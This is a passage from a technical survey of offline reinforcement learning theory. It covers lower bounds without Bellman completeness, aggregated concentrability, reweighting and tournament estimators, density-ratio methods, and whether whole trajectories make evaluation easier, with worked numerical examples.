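All intermediate states in an environment have the same value, whether planted or not. In type A, an unplanted state reaches Z with probability 3/4 and gets 1/3 there, so its value is 1/4, the same as a planted state's. All type A environments therefore share one true value function, f_A, and all type B environments share another, f_B. F contains only these two functions. Since later actions make no difference, F also contains Q^π for every policy π, which is a much stronger condition than the conjecture requires.

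With a million intermediate states, there are more than 10^300,000 ways to choose the planted half. If each choice had its own value function, log|F| would grow with N, and we would expect a large sample complexity. But here |F| is 2, and F contains no information about the division.

Bellman completeness would rule this out. In a type B environment, the update of f_A is 1/2 at planted states and 1/6 at unplanted ones. A class complete in every environment would need a separate function for each choice of planted states, so log|F| would be proportional to N. The guarantees for complete classes still hold, but the number of records they require grows with the number of states.

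The same calculation shows why the learner can't just check which function satisfies the Bellman equation. In type A, the wrong function f_B has a Bellman error of +1/4 at planted states and −1/4 at unplanted ones, which cancel in any average over all intermediate states. The squared errors don't cancel, but each record has only one next state, so the learner observes them mixed with noise from the random transitions. Two records from the same state would help, because the product of their errors averages to the squared Bellman error.

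Random transitions are essential here. With deterministic transitions there is no noise to remove, so realizability and concentrability are enough, as Foster and colleagues point out. The learner can pick the function with the smallest squared Bellman error, using an algorithm that Chen and Jiang had already analysed.

### Seeing the same state twice

The most useful coincidence is a record of the risky action that ends in the state where another record begins. That shared state is always planted, and the second record ends in X with probability 1/4 in type A and 1/2 in type B. Among n records, the expected number of such matches is about n²/(32N). With N = one trillion intermediate states, a million records contain 0.03 matches on average. Thirty million records contain about 28, enough to tell the two types apart fairly reliably.

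So on the order of √N records are enough. That many are also necessary for this family, because if no state repeats, the two types produce almost identical data once we average over the possible sets of planted states.

The theorem of Foster and colleagues has a smaller exponent, which comes from the method of proof. For every S ≥ 9 and every discount factor between 1/2 and 1, there are a data distribution, a class F with two functions and a family of environments with two actions and at most S states, such that:

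- F contains Q^π for every policy π, and all-policy concentrability is at most 16
- every algorithm with fewer than c·S^(1/3) records loses at least c′/(1 − γ) in some environment of the family, where c and c′ are fixed constants.

The proof explicitly requires n ≤ (S − 5)^(1/3)/20, which covers only about five records when there are a million states. The bound matters because it grows without limit as S grows. If the states are black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, the bound is above 2^3,300 records.

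A learner that can experiment would try the risky action a few dozen times and average the rewards. The gap between learning with and without experiments can therefore be arbitrarily large. This holds even for linear classes with two features, since f_A and f_B can be the features. Evaluating the policy "take the risky action" is just as hard as choosing an action, because the learner would have to tell 1/4 from 1/2.

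The theorem shows that realizability and bounded concentrability don't suffice, even if F contains Q^π for every policy π and concentrability is bounded for all policies. Every environment in the family has the same F and data distribution, so every algorithm fails on a single pair that satisfies both conditions. As Chen and Jiang had foreseen, this doesn't mean completeness is necessary.

### Data from states that no policy visits

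Foster and colleagues call this phenomenon over-coverage. The problem is hard because the data include the unplanted states but not what follows them. With only planted states in the data, one could solve it by counting how often they lead to X, so someone who knew the environment could make the problem easy by deleting the records of unplanted states. Adding Z to the data would also solve it, because Z's reward would be observed. Concentrability doesn't capture this difficulty, because it only requires enough data on the states that policies reach.

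No behaviour policy could have collected these data, but a second theorem shows that the problem can also arise with admissible data. Its construction replaces Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states. The unplanted states in that layer lead to the planted states of a further layer, and so on for L layers. The risky action picks layer l with probability proportional to 1/2^l. Every state is now reachable, but Z can be reached only with probability of order 1/2^L, so the data can almost always omit it without raising concentrability much. The proof works backwards from the last layer, which looks like the original construction, and the learner's uncertainty about each layer carries over to the one before. Foster and colleagues call this weak over-coverage.

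For any bound C ≥ 64 on concentrability, the number of records must be at least a constant times the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)).

With many states and a long horizon, the middle term determines the bound. It is 4 for C = 64 and about a million for C = 640. So no guarantee can be polynomial in concentrability and the horizon, but the theorem doesn't rule out such a guarantee for data with a small fixed C. The result for arbitrary data does rule it out, because that result holds even with C = 16.

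The data in this construction come from the mixture of the first two steps, a mixture Jia and colleagues don't count as admissible. They point out that the proof relies on leaving out the later steps, whose records would reveal the answer, so the question remained open for data from every step.

### Merging states with the same value

Jia and colleagues answered it for policy evaluation and also gave a general explanation. Suppose that no state appears twice in the data and that every function in F assigns the same values to two states. The learner then has no way of knowing whether the two states behave alike, and it can only pool their records. Pooling gives it a model of the process that may differ from the real one:

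1. At each step, put states into the same group if every function in F assigns them the same values.
2. For each group, take the records in which the action is the one the target policy π would choose, and compute the fraction T̄ that lead to each group at the next step.
3. Start from the true initial distribution and follow T̄. The resulting probability of each group is its aggregated occupancy d̄.

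In symbols, for a group φ at one step and a group φ′ at the next,

T̄(φ′ | φ) = Σ μ(x, π(x)) P(φ′ | x, π(x)) / Σ μ(x, π(x)),

where both sums run over the states x in φ. The weights come from the data distribution, although the target policy may visit the states in a group in quite different proportions.

Aggregated concentrability is the largest ratio of d̄ to the data share, over all steps and all sets of groups whose aggregated occupancy is at least ε. The data share again counts only records with the target policy's action. Ordinary concentrability is infinite if the data miss even a state with a one-in-a-million probability, and the threshold ε prevents this.

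In the construction with planted states, the intermediate states form one group. Three eighths of their records lead to Z, so the merged model gives Z a probability of 3/8 under the risky action, although the real probability is zero. There are no data from Z, so aggregated concentrability is infinite, while ordinary concentrability is 16.

A smaller example shows how the coefficient can grow with the horizon. Each step has three states, x, y and z, and F assigns x and y the same value. The target policy starts in x, moves to y, then moves to z and stays there. All records use the target policy's action.

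| Step | Real state | Data | Merged probability of {x, y} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | all x | 1 |
| 2 | y | half x, half y | 1 |
| 3 | z | 1/8 x, 7/8 z | 1/2 |
| h > 3 | z | 2^(−h) x, the rest z | 1/2 |

At step 2, half of the group's records come from x and lead to y, which is in the group at the next step, while the other half lead to z. The merged probability of the group therefore falls to 1/2. From step 3 on, all of the group's records come from x and lead back into the group, so the probability stays at 1/2. The group's share of the data halves at every step, so the aggregated coefficient at step h is 2^(h−1), or about 524,000 at step 20. The true concentrability is 2 however long the process runs, because the policy leaves the group early.

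The data in this example thin out by design, but an ordinary behaviour policy can produce the same effect. In the example of Jia and colleagues, the target action again moves the process from x to y to z. A second action leaves the process in x or y with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves it to z. The behaviour policy takes the target action only once in H² steps, and at the start x is H − 1 times as likely as y. Most records from the group {x, y} therefore come from x, and the group's share of the data roughly halves at every step. In the merged model, the group keeps at least a fraction (H − 1)/(H + 2) of its probability per step, and at least 1/41 is left at the end.

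All-policy concentrability is at most 8H³ in this example, while aggregated concentrability is at least 2^(H−7). For H = 40 steps, these bounds are 512,000 and 8.6 billion.

### From a mismatch to a lower bound

A large aggregated coefficient is harmful only if the merged model matters to the true return. To make it matter, Jia and colleagues build two environments where the poorly covered groups give a small positive reward in one and a small negative reward in the other. They also add transitions to two extra states with rewards of 1 and −1. Shifting a little probability between these transitions raises or lowers each state's value until every state in a group has exactly the value the merged model gives it.

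The shifts average out over a group's records, so the pooled records look the same in both environments. Finally, a large block of states replaces each original state, so states rarely repeat. The target policy's return now depends on the sign of a reward that the policy may never collect.

This works for every transition model, every grouping, every data distribution and every target policy that takes the same action throughout each group. The resulting problems have a two-function class that contains Q^π, and their concentrability is within a constant factor of the original. Up to logarithms, evaluation takes at least C̄/ε records, where C̄ is the aggregated coefficient. (The theorem gives the accuracy as ε, but the two returns in the proof are only ε/H apart, so it really applies to an accuracy of order ε/H.)

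Applied to the example with 8H³, this gives an exponential lower bound for admissible data, and a further reduction extends it to whole trajectories.

In the other direction, Jia and colleagues prove that an algorithm can evaluate π to within order ε from

n ≈ C̄·H⁶ log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴

records whenever F contains Q^π. The algorithm compares functions in pairs and merges states on which both functions of a pair are nearly constant. The coefficient here is the largest over all pairs in F, with a lower threshold of ε²/H².

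### How close this is to a characterisation

Both bounds are linear in the aggregated coefficient C̄, so for policy evaluation with a realizable class, C̄ determines whether the number of records needed in the worst case is polynomial or exponential. The number itself is much less certain. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is about 10·C̄ and the upper bound is about 10¹⁰·C̄, before constants and logarithms. Part of this gap arises because the algorithm has to round values, which creates on the order of 1/ε² groups.

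Necessity here is still in the minimax sense. The lower bound covers every transition model and grouping, not just one special construction, but the proof still relies on choosing the rewards, the class F and the number of states in each block. In the three-state example, a learner that ignores F and treats x, y and z separately can evaluate the policy from a number of records polynomial in H, even though the aggregated coefficient is exponential. A large coefficient makes evaluation hard only if there are so many states that they don't repeat in the data and only F indicates which of them are alike.

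The coefficient can also be smaller than ordinary concentrability. If every function in F assigns the same value to all states at a given step, those states form a single group. The coefficient is then one over the target action's share of the data, regardless of which states the data cover. This makes sense because averaging the recorded rewards for the target action at each step gives the right return.

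The result covers only policy evaluation, and Jia and colleagues leave policy learning open. Concentrability is bounded for all policies in their example, so the difficulty doesn't come from poor coverage of other policies.

### Evaluation by reweighting

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, prove an evaluation guarantee for general classes that assumes only that F contains Q^π, and the bound has no term for the size of F. This may seem to contradict the lower bounds above.

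Their algorithm gives every trajectory i a weight w_h(i) at every step h and estimates the return as the weighted average of the rewards, summed over the steps. It determines the weights from the first step to the last. The weights at step 0, before anything has happened, are all 1. At step h, the algorithm picks the weights that minimise the matching loss

L_h = max over f in F of | avg[ w_h f(s_h, a_h) ] − avg[ w_{h−1} f(s_h, π) ] |,

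where the averages run over the n trajectories and f(s, π) is the value of f at s averaged over the actions of π. The previous weights make the recorded states resemble those that π would reach. The new weights also have to correct for the recorded actions, but only as far as functions in F can detect the difference. If several choices have the same loss, the algorithm takes the one with the smallest mean square.

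The two-step process from the first section shows how F affects the weights. The target policy always goes left, and the behaviour policy goes left with probability 0.75 in s. If F contains all functions, the first-step weights are 1.33 for left and 0 for right. The table gives the second-step weights when F contains all functions and when it contains only multiples of Q^π, as if the learner knew the second-step values except for their scale.

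| Pair | Data | Q^π | Weight, all functions | Weight, multiples of Q^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, left | 0.54 | 1 | 1.48 | 1.36 |
| u, right | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v, left | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v, right | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.68 |

Both sets of weights give the correct return of 0.8. Only the weights computed with all functions are the true ratios of the target policy's occupancy to the data distribution. The smaller class gives a positive weight to going right in v, which the target policy never does. But its weights have a smaller root mean square, 1.04 instead of 1.18, which means less noise.

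### The proof

The proof takes a few lines. It adds a dummy first pair at step 0. This pair has no reward, and its value is the return of π.

1. By the Bellman equation, each reward r_h equals Q^π(s_h, a_h) − Q^π(s_{h+1}, π) plus noise that averages zero. The weights at step h depend only on what happened up to a_h, so they can't be correlated with this noise. With probability 1 − δ, replacing the rewards at step h by the difference changes the estimate by at most V‖w_h‖√(2 ln(2(H+1)/δ)/n), where ‖w_h‖ is the root mean square of the weights and V the largest possible return.
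2. Replace w_h Q^π(s_{h+1}, π) by w_{h+1} Q^π(s_{h+1}, a_{h+1}). Since Q^π is in F, the averages differ by at most the matching loss L_{h+1}.
3. The sum now consists of differences between w_h Q^π(s_h, a_h) and the same expression one step later. Everything cancels except the term for step 0, which is the true return.

The error is therefore at most

Σ L_h + V √(2 ln(2(H+1)/δ)/n) · Σ ‖w_h‖.

The usual bounds contain log|F| because their proofs control chance errors for all functions in F at once. This proof needs to control chance errors only in the first step, and only for Q^π. The matching loss is computed from the data and appears unchanged in the bound.

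If a deterministic target policy collected the data, all weights can be 1 and the matching loss is zero. The estimate is then the average of the recorded returns, so its accuracy doesn't depend on F. Earlier bounds for general classes contained log|F| even in this case.

Everything in the bound except V and δ comes from the data and the algorithm, so the learner can compute its own error bar. The error bar is valid only if F contains Q^π.

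### Why the lower bounds still hold

The theorem does not limit the size of the weights. In the ten-step construction of Wang and colleagues, the recorded last-step rewards average r₀, while the return is 1,024r₀. Any weights that recover the return from these rewards must therefore average 1,024. Reducing the resulting noise takes on the order of a million records, which agrees with the lower bound. For linear classes, Li and Jiang show that their algorithm gives the same answer as fitted evaluation when the feature covariances are invertible. They also show that, with unlimited data, the mean-square weight for these classes is a finite-horizon version of the feature-dynamics coverage of Amortila and colleagues.

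The weights also connect the algorithm to the merged model. If F consists of all functions that depend only on a state's group and the action, then with unlimited data, matching gives every record of the target action in a group the weight d̄/μ, the ratio that defines aggregated concentrability.

In the 40-step example of Jia and colleagues, this makes the root-mean-square weight at the last step at least 18,000. Reducing the error bound to 1% of V would require about 50 trillion trajectories. With a million trajectories, the data almost certainly contain no record from the group {x, y} at step 40. No weights can then match the group's probability in the merged model, so the matching loss stays above zero. In both cases the bound shows that the learner's estimate is unreliable.

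A guarantee made before seeing the data does depend on the size of F. Li and Jiang derive one from the weights that unlimited data would give. Its main term, of order 1/√n, still does not depend on F, but a smaller term of order 1/n and the required minimum number of trajectories both depend on the complexity of F and on how much errors can grow as the algorithm carries them from step to step. Under Bellman completeness, this growth factor is at most 1, and the mean-square weight is at most the concentrability of the target policy. Without completeness, good concentrability does not limit the weights in this way.

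The proof also requires the data to consist of complete trajectories that are independent of each other. If the behaviour policy adapts to earlier trajectories, the weights may no longer be independent of the noise. Li and Jiang expect similar difficulties with infinite-horizon discounted problems. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (Kallus, 2025) also avoids assuming completeness, but it requires a second function class that contains the target policy's occupancy ratios.

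A problem with large weights isn't necessarily hard, and a larger class can sometimes make the weights smaller. In the 40-step example, if F contains all functions of the three states instead of only those that assign the same values to x and y, the weights become the true occupancy ratios. Their root mean square then drops from at least 18,000 to at most about 720. Enlarging F preserves realizability, so the learner can try several classes and keep the one with the smallest error bound, which adds a logarithmic term for the number of classes tried. This helps only if some larger class has small weights. When there are too many states for them to repeat, the class of all functions doesn't have this advantage, because its matching conditions include state-action pairs that never occur in the data.

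## Two stronger assumptions that make learning possible again

Foster and colleagues' lower bound does not rule out guarantees that replace completeness with another assumption. One option is to require better data. Another is to give the learner a second class of functions, which describe how much more often each state-action pair occurs under a policy than in the data.

### Comparing value functions in pairs

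Realizability is nearly enough when the state-action pairs are divided into groups and the class contains every function that is constant on each group. Fitting this class to regression targets averages the targets within each group. These averages are the Bellman update of a merged process in which each group has the average reward and transition probabilities of its records. Aggregated concentrability is based on a similar process. If every group has data, the merged process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so exactly one function equals its own update.

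If Q* is constant on each group of state-action pairs, it is the solution of the projected Bellman equation. The Bellman update leaves Q* unchanged, and so does averaging within each group, because Q* is already constant there. The learner can check this equation because each group contains many records, so the noise from random next states averages out.

Most classes don't have this form. The learner could split the groups until every function in F is constant on each of them, but there would be far too many groups. With values rounded to 20 levels, ten functions can create about ten trillion groups, while two functions create at most 400. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, therefore compare functions two at a time:

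1. Round the values of every function in F to a grid.
2. For two functions f and f′, put state-action pairs into the same group if the rounded f gives them equal values and the rounded f′ does too.
3. Average the targets r + γ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) within each group. The error of f against f′ is the root-mean-square difference between f and these averages on the data.
4. Score f by its largest error against any f′, and act greedily on the function with the lowest score.

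Q* gets a score near zero because every partition used to compare it with another function can represent it. Each wrong function is also compared with Q*, and on the partition used for that comparison, only Q* satisfies the equation. Comparisons between two wrong functions can give meaningless results, but these can only raise a wrong function's score.

In the two-step process, suppose f values going right in v at 0.9 instead of 0.5, and its first-step values are consistent with this mistake. Then f gives 0.9 to both (s, right) and (v, right), and Q* gives 0.5 to both, so the two pairs form a group. Under f, the target is 0.9 for records from (s, right) and 0.5 for records from (v, right). With data shares of 0.25 and 0.20, the average target is 0.72, which differs from the 0.9 that f gives the group and so reveals the error. Under Q*, the average target is 0.5, which matches the value Q*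 gives the group.

The tournament also narrowed the search for a proof of Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture. Pairwise comparison extends any method that works for all classes of two functions to larger classes, so if the conjecture was true, there had to be a hard example with only two functions, such as the one Foster and colleagues constructed.

### Push-forward coverage

The merged process can contain paths that the real one lacks, and errors spread along them. Xie and Jiang give an example with γ = 0.9. Both actions in the start state give a reward of 1, but one leads to a state with value 0 and the other to a state with value 1, for a total of 1.9. Another state, x, which no policy reaches, gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state y with value 0. The data cover everything except y.

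A wrong function assigns 10 to y, and 7 to both x and the worse starting action. The tournament groups x with that starting action, and x has twice as many records. The target is 1 for the starting action and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for x, so the group's average is (1 + 2 × 10)/3 = 7, which matches the assigned value. The wrong function therefore passes with zero error even with unlimited data, and its greedy policy takes the worse action. Concentrability is small because no policy reaches x or y, so this is another case of over-coverage.

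Push-forward coverage rules this out with two requirements:

- In every state, each action has a conditional probability of at least 1/C_A in the data.
- For every state-action pair, reachable or not, the probability of each next state is at most C_S times that state's share of the data. The same holds for the probability of each starting state.

In the example, x always leads to y and y has no data, so C_S is infinite and the condition excludes the example. The condition also excludes the construction of Foster and colleagues, where unplanted states lead to the unrecorded state Z. If the condition holds for a process, it also holds for every merged version of that process, because merging only averages transition probabilities and an average can't exceed the largest of them.

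With C = C_S·C_A, the tournament comes within a fraction ε of the largest possible return using

n ≈ C² log(|F|/δ)/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴)

records, up to constants and further logarithms. Halving the error takes 16 times as many records. Half of the exponent of ε is the usual price of regression. The other half comes from the grid, since a finer grid creates more groups, on the order of 1/ε² of them, and the learner has to estimate an average for each. For C = 25, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 600 trillion before the logarithm.

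The method is also computationally impractical for large classes, because it takes about m²n operations for m functions and n records. It is better suited to choosing among a few value functions produced by other algorithms, and *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops this use.

Push-forward coverage can be only slightly stronger than concentrability. In the two-step process, C_S is 2.5 because going right in s always leads to v, which has 40% of the second-step data. C_A is 10 because the behaviour policy goes right in u only 10% of the time. Their product is 25, while the all-policy concentrability is 13.3.

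With deterministic transitions, C_S can be much larger than the concentrability coefficient. Every possible next state must then make up at least 1/C_S of the data distribution, so C_S is at least the number of such states. Xie and Jiang describe an extreme case with one action, where every state leads back to itself. If the process starts from the data distribution, concentrability is 1, but with a million states C_S is at least a million.

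The condition is more plausible when transitions are diffuse. Suppose each transition first draws one of d hidden factors, with probabilities that depend on the state and action, and then draws the next state from that factor's distribution. If the starting distribution is a mixture of the same factors and the data are spread evenly over factors and actions, C is at most d times the number of actions, however many states there are. A linear class would be complete here if the learner had the factor probabilities as features, but the tournament doesn't require them.

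### Weighting Bellman errors by the density ratio

The other option builds on the identity behind Bellman-consistent pessimism. The Bellman errors f − T^π f, averaged over the state-action pairs that π visits at each step and summed over the steps, equal the error in f's estimate of π's return. In this sum, the next-state term inside T^π f at one step cancels f at the following step, since both are averages of f over the same visits. This leaves the value f gives π at the start minus the sum of the average rewards, which is π's true return. Jiang and Xie call this cancellation "Bellman error telescoping".

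The data follow μ instead of the policy's occupancy d, so each state-action pair's error is weighted by the density ratio w = d/μ. In an average over the data, the pair then contributes μ × (d/μ) × error, which equals d × error.

As a numerical check, suppose f assigns 0.6 to every state-action pair in the two-step process, and π always goes left. The true return is 0.8, so f underestimates it by 0.2. The Bellman error of going left is zero at the first step. At the second step, it is −0.4 at (u, left) and 0.6 at (v, left). The weights are 1.48 and 1, so the weighted average is 0.54 × 1.48 × (−0.4) + 0.20 × 1 × 0.6 = −0.2, which matches the underestimate. The unweighted average over all second-step records is only −0.04, which would make f look almost correct.

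The learner doesn't know w, but it can use a class W of weight functions that contains w. It keeps the functions in F whose weighted average Bellman error is close to zero for every weight function in W. None of these averages squares the Bellman error, so one next state per record is enough. Q^π passes this test even with wrong weights, because its Bellman error is zero everywhere. Any function that passes has a small average error under the true w, so its estimate of the return is accurate.

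For evaluation, it is therefore enough that F contains Q^π, W contains the ratio of π, and the ratio is bounded. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because in the construction with planted states, the ratio of the risky action is zero at the unplanted states. W would therefore have to contain a different function for every possible division of the states into planted and unplanted, just as a complete class would.

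### Finding the best policy with a gap

Extending this to policy learning is harder because the learner doesn't know which policy's ratio matters. Earlier methods required F to contain the value function of every candidate policy, or W to contain every candidate's ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (Chen and Jiang, 2022) requires only that F contain Q* and W contain the ratio of π*, with data that cover only π*.

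Their learner keeps the functions whose weighted Bellman errors, now under the optimality operator T, are at most a small tolerance η. Among these, it picks the function with the lowest value at the start. Q* is one of the functions kept, so this lowest value is at most the optimal return, apart from chance errors in the test. As in the analysis of fitted Q-iteration, it falls below the optimal return by at most the total Bellman error along the path of π*. The errors on this path are small on average because W contains the ratio of π*, so over H steps the shortfall is at most of order Hη. About C²H⁵ log(|F||W|)/ε² records are therefore enough to estimate the optimal return to within ε.

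Knowing this return doesn't provide a policy that achieves it. Suppose going left at the start earns a total reward of 1, going right earns 0, and the data contain only the left route. A function that wrongly assigns 1 to both routes has zero error on the data and the correct starting value. Its greedy policy earns 0 if it breaks the tie by going right.

Chen and Jiang exclude such ties by assuming an action gap, meaning that in every state the best action beats the second best by at least a fixed amount g under Q*. The learner first discards all functions in F with a smaller gap. Each time the learned policy disagrees with π* along the route of π*, f rates its own choice at least g above the action of π*. These differences add to the starting value, which can't exceed the optimal return, so their expected total is at most of order Hη and the expected number of disagreements is at most of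 order Hη/g. A disagreement costs at most H, which gives a loss of order H²η/g. The sample complexity is then of order

C²H⁷ log(|F||W|)/(ε²g²).

With ten steps and a gap of 0.1, learning the policy takes 10,000 times as many records as estimating its return to the same accuracy. If the gap is unknown, the learner can start with a large guess and keep halving it, testing each resulting policy in the real environment. It stops when a policy's return matches the estimated optimal return. The number of test runs doesn't depend on the size of F or W.

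### Regularisation instead of a gap

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, choose an occupancy directly. They maximise its average reward while requiring each state's share to equal its share of starts plus the discounted flow into it. Enforcing this requirement introduces one number per state, and the correct numbers are the optimal state values. Writing the occupancy as wμ turns the problem into averages over the data, which the learner can estimate using W and a class of state-value functions.

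This method also fails when optimal actions tie. In their example, both starting actions are optimal, but one leads to a state with no data, where the learner has to guess which of two actions gives the reward. The objective doesn't distinguish between the starting actions because the states they lead to have the same optimal value.

The remedy is to subtract α times the average of w² over the data (or of another strongly convex function of w) from the objective. The solution is then unique and stays within the data. An estimate whose objective is within η of the best has a root-mean-square distance of order √(η/α) from the right w. Since η shrinks like 1/√n, limiting the loss to ε relative to the regularised optimum requires on the order of 1/(α²ε⁴) records. Getting within ε of the true optimum requires shrinking α in proportion to ε, which raises the number of records to the order of 1/ε⁶.

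| Result | Data must cover | Classes must contain | Further assumption | Growth in 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Jiang | every transition (push-forward) | Q* | none | 4th power |
| Chen and Jiang (2022) | π* | Q* and the ratio of π* | action gap | 2nd power |
| Zhan and colleagues, against the regularised optimum | regularised optimal policy | its ratio and the regularised state values | α fixed | 4th power |
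| Zhan and colleagues, against the true optimum | π* and the regularised optimal policy | the same | α shrinks with ε | 6th power |

Halving the error against the true optimum takes 64 times as many records with regularisation, but only four times as many with a fixed gap. Work from 2026 improves on both results. Chen and Jiang also object that the regularised state values don't satisfy a Bellman equation, which makes it hard to judge whether a class contains them. But the method of Zhan and colleagues can handle data that don't cover π*. If the learner puts an upper limit on w, and the data come from the behaviour policy's occupancy, a version of the method finds a policy nearly as good as the best one within that limit. The classes must then contain the solution to this limited problem.

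### Occupancy weights in fitted Q-evaluation

Density ratios can also keep fitted evaluation from diverging when F isn't complete. Van der Laan and Kallus leave the regression targets unchanged but weight each record by the ratio of a target-policy occupancy to the data distribution.

The occupancy starts from the states in the data and uses a discount β. It equals 1 − β times the starting distribution plus β times its own distribution one step later, so the later distribution is at most 1/β times the occupancy everywhere. Looking one step ahead therefore multiplies the mean squared difference between two functions by at most 1/β. The Bellman update also multiplies the difference by γ, so it multiplies the root-mean-square distance between the functions by at most γ/√β, which is below 1 if β exceeds γ². Projection onto a convex class never increases distances measured with the same weights,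 so the iteration then converges. If F contains Q^π, it converges to Q^π.

This works in the process with values θ and 2θ, where unweighted fitted evaluation diverged. With γ = β = 0.9 and half of the data from each state, the occupancy is 0.05 for state 1 and 0.95 for state 2, so the weights are 0.1 and 1.9. Each round then multiplies θ by 0.912 instead of 1.08.

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights, using a second class that contains the true ratio. The error this adds in each round is at most on the order of the relative error in the weights times the size of the part of the Bellman update that F can't represent. Under completeness F can represent the whole update, so wrong weights add no such error. If F is only assumed to contain Q^π, the unrepresented part is zero at Q^π and small nearby. For sufficiently regular classes, the added error then scales as a higher power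 of the weight error. For functions of one variable with bounded slope it is the third power, so a relative error of 10% in the weights adds on the order of 0.1%, up to constants that may be large. Without such regularity, the added error can be proportional to the weight error.

For linear classes that contain Q^π, weight errors don't change the final answer as long as the iteration still converges. In the example, it converges whenever the weighted share of state 2 exceeds two thirds, so the estimate of 0.95 can be quite far off without changing the answer. Unweighted evaluation amounts to setting all weights to 1, an error that more data can't reduce.

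The theory requires a convex class, which excludes standard neural networks, and an occupancy ratio bounded above and away from zero. In a simulated pole-balancing task with 25,000 transitions per dataset, estimated weights lowered the mean absolute error of the value estimate from 6.00 to 5.15. They helped in 44 of 50 datasets.

### Is any of these assumptions necessary?

Since several different additions get around the lower bound, completeness is not necessary even for a general guarantee.

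Push-forward coverage isn't necessary either. With deterministic transitions, realizability and concentrability are enough, although C_S can be as large as the number of states. Even the tournament can succeed without push-forward coverage. If every state leads only to itself, merging states with the data's weights leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the merged process never visits any state more often than it appears in the data. Xie and Jiang explain that their proof actually needs coverage of the distributions that arise in merged processes. This condition is close to aggregated concentrability, for which Jia and colleagues later proved a minimax lower bound in policy evaluation.

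W also doesn't need to contain the exact density ratio. When F is complete, the methods of the earlier sections work without W. Even without completeness, Chen and Jiang show that W only has to contain a function that gives the same average Bellman errors as the true ratio for every f in F. In the earlier example with doses 1 and 2, the true ratio is infinite, but a constant weight of 2 is enough because every function's error doubles with the dose. This example is also a counterexample to the remark by Zhan and colleagues that bounded concentrability for the optimal policy is necessary to compete with that policy.

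The evidence for needing a gap or regularisation is weaker still, because the examples with ties show only that particular algorithms fail. In both examples, a learner would succeed if it avoided routes into states without data. A learner can't use that rule in large state spaces, where most next states never appear again in the data, but neither paper proves that every algorithm fails there. It is therefore still open whether Q*, the ratio of π* and data covering π* would be enough without a gap or regularisation.

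## Whole trajectories instead of separate transitions

Push-forward coverage and density-ratio classes avoid the lower bounds by adding assumptions. Another possibility is to leave the steps of each episode linked together, which keeps more of the data. Most of the lower bounds so far concern separate transitions. If whole trajectories made the same problems easy, a characterisation would have to depend on the format of the data as well as on F and μ.

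### What a trajectory shows

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* contains a three-step problem in which the outcome depends on whether the data consists of whole trajectories or separate transitions. In a simplified version, the learner first goes left or right. One choice leads to a random state in a large group A and the other to a random state in a large group B, but the learner doesn't know which choice leads to which group. Every state in A then leads to one end state, and every state in B to another.

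Each end state has three actions, and the data contain only the third. The third action gives a reward of 1 after B but 1/2 after A. After A, one of the other two actions gives 1 and the other gives −2, but the data don't show which. The learner should therefore aim for B and take the third action. A class built to contain Q* doesn't help the learner find B, because the optimal value of every middle state is 1.

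With separate transitions, one record shows that going right leads to a middle state w, and another shows that a middle state w′ leads to B's end state. The learner can connect the two only if w and w′ are the same state, which is rare when the groups are large, as in the construction with planted states. A single trajectory that goes right is enough to show which end state follows.

### A reduction that breaks the links

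The construction that Jia and colleagues used to prove an exponential lower bound for evaluation with admissible data also fails when the learner has whole trajectories. In their 40-step example, a learner with separate transitions has to pool the states x and y. In the pooled records, at least 86% of the group's probability appears to remain in the group after two target actions. But the target action leads from x to y and from y to z, so every trajectory that begins with two target actions is in z at the third step. The behaviour policy takes the target action once in 1,600 steps, so about one trajectory in 2.6 million begins this way. The number of trajectories needed to see one grows only polynomially with the horizon.

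Jia and colleagues restore the difficulty by changing the process:

1. Replace every step except the last with K copies of itself.
2. In the first K − 1 copies, the target action leaves the state unchanged. The other action replaces it with a fresh draw from that step's data distribution.
3. In the last copy, both actions work as in the original process.
4. The new behaviour policy tosses a fair coin in the first K − 1 copies and acts like the old behaviour policy in the last one.

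Unless all K − 1 tosses select the target action, the state in the last copy is a fresh draw, independent of earlier steps. With K = 21, two original steps remain linked in only about one trajectory in a million. The rest of the trajectory is effectively a series of unconnected admissible records. The target policy never redraws its state, so its return stays the same, and its concentrability at most doubles.

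The final part of the argument turns admissible records into trajectories. Given K records for each step of the original process, a program can join them into artificial trajectories almost exactly like those of the new process, using the additional records to supply the redrawn states. Any method that could evaluate policies efficiently from trajectories could therefore do so from admissible records too, which the earlier lower bound rules out.

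K has to grow in proportion to H to keep surviving links rare among exponentially many trajectories. The new process then has on the order of H² steps, so the bound is exponential in the square root of its length and still grows faster than any polynomial. The theorem also requires an accuracy of order 1/H.

Few real processes have an action that redraws the state at random. The bound is again minimax, so it shows that trajectories aren't enough for evaluation in general when F is only assumed to contain the target policy's value function. Jia and colleagues ask whether some mild further assumption would let a learner benefit from trajectories.

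### Linear values for every policy

Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, proved a positive result under one such assumption, that the value function of every policy is linear in d known features. If the data are trajectories from a single behaviour policy with all-policy concentrability C, about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² of them are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, however many states there are.

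*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) reduced this to C³H⁷d³/ε². The result matters because the growth is polynomial, but the formula still gives 10 trillion trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, when C, H and d are all 10 and the error is 1 out of a maximum return of 10.

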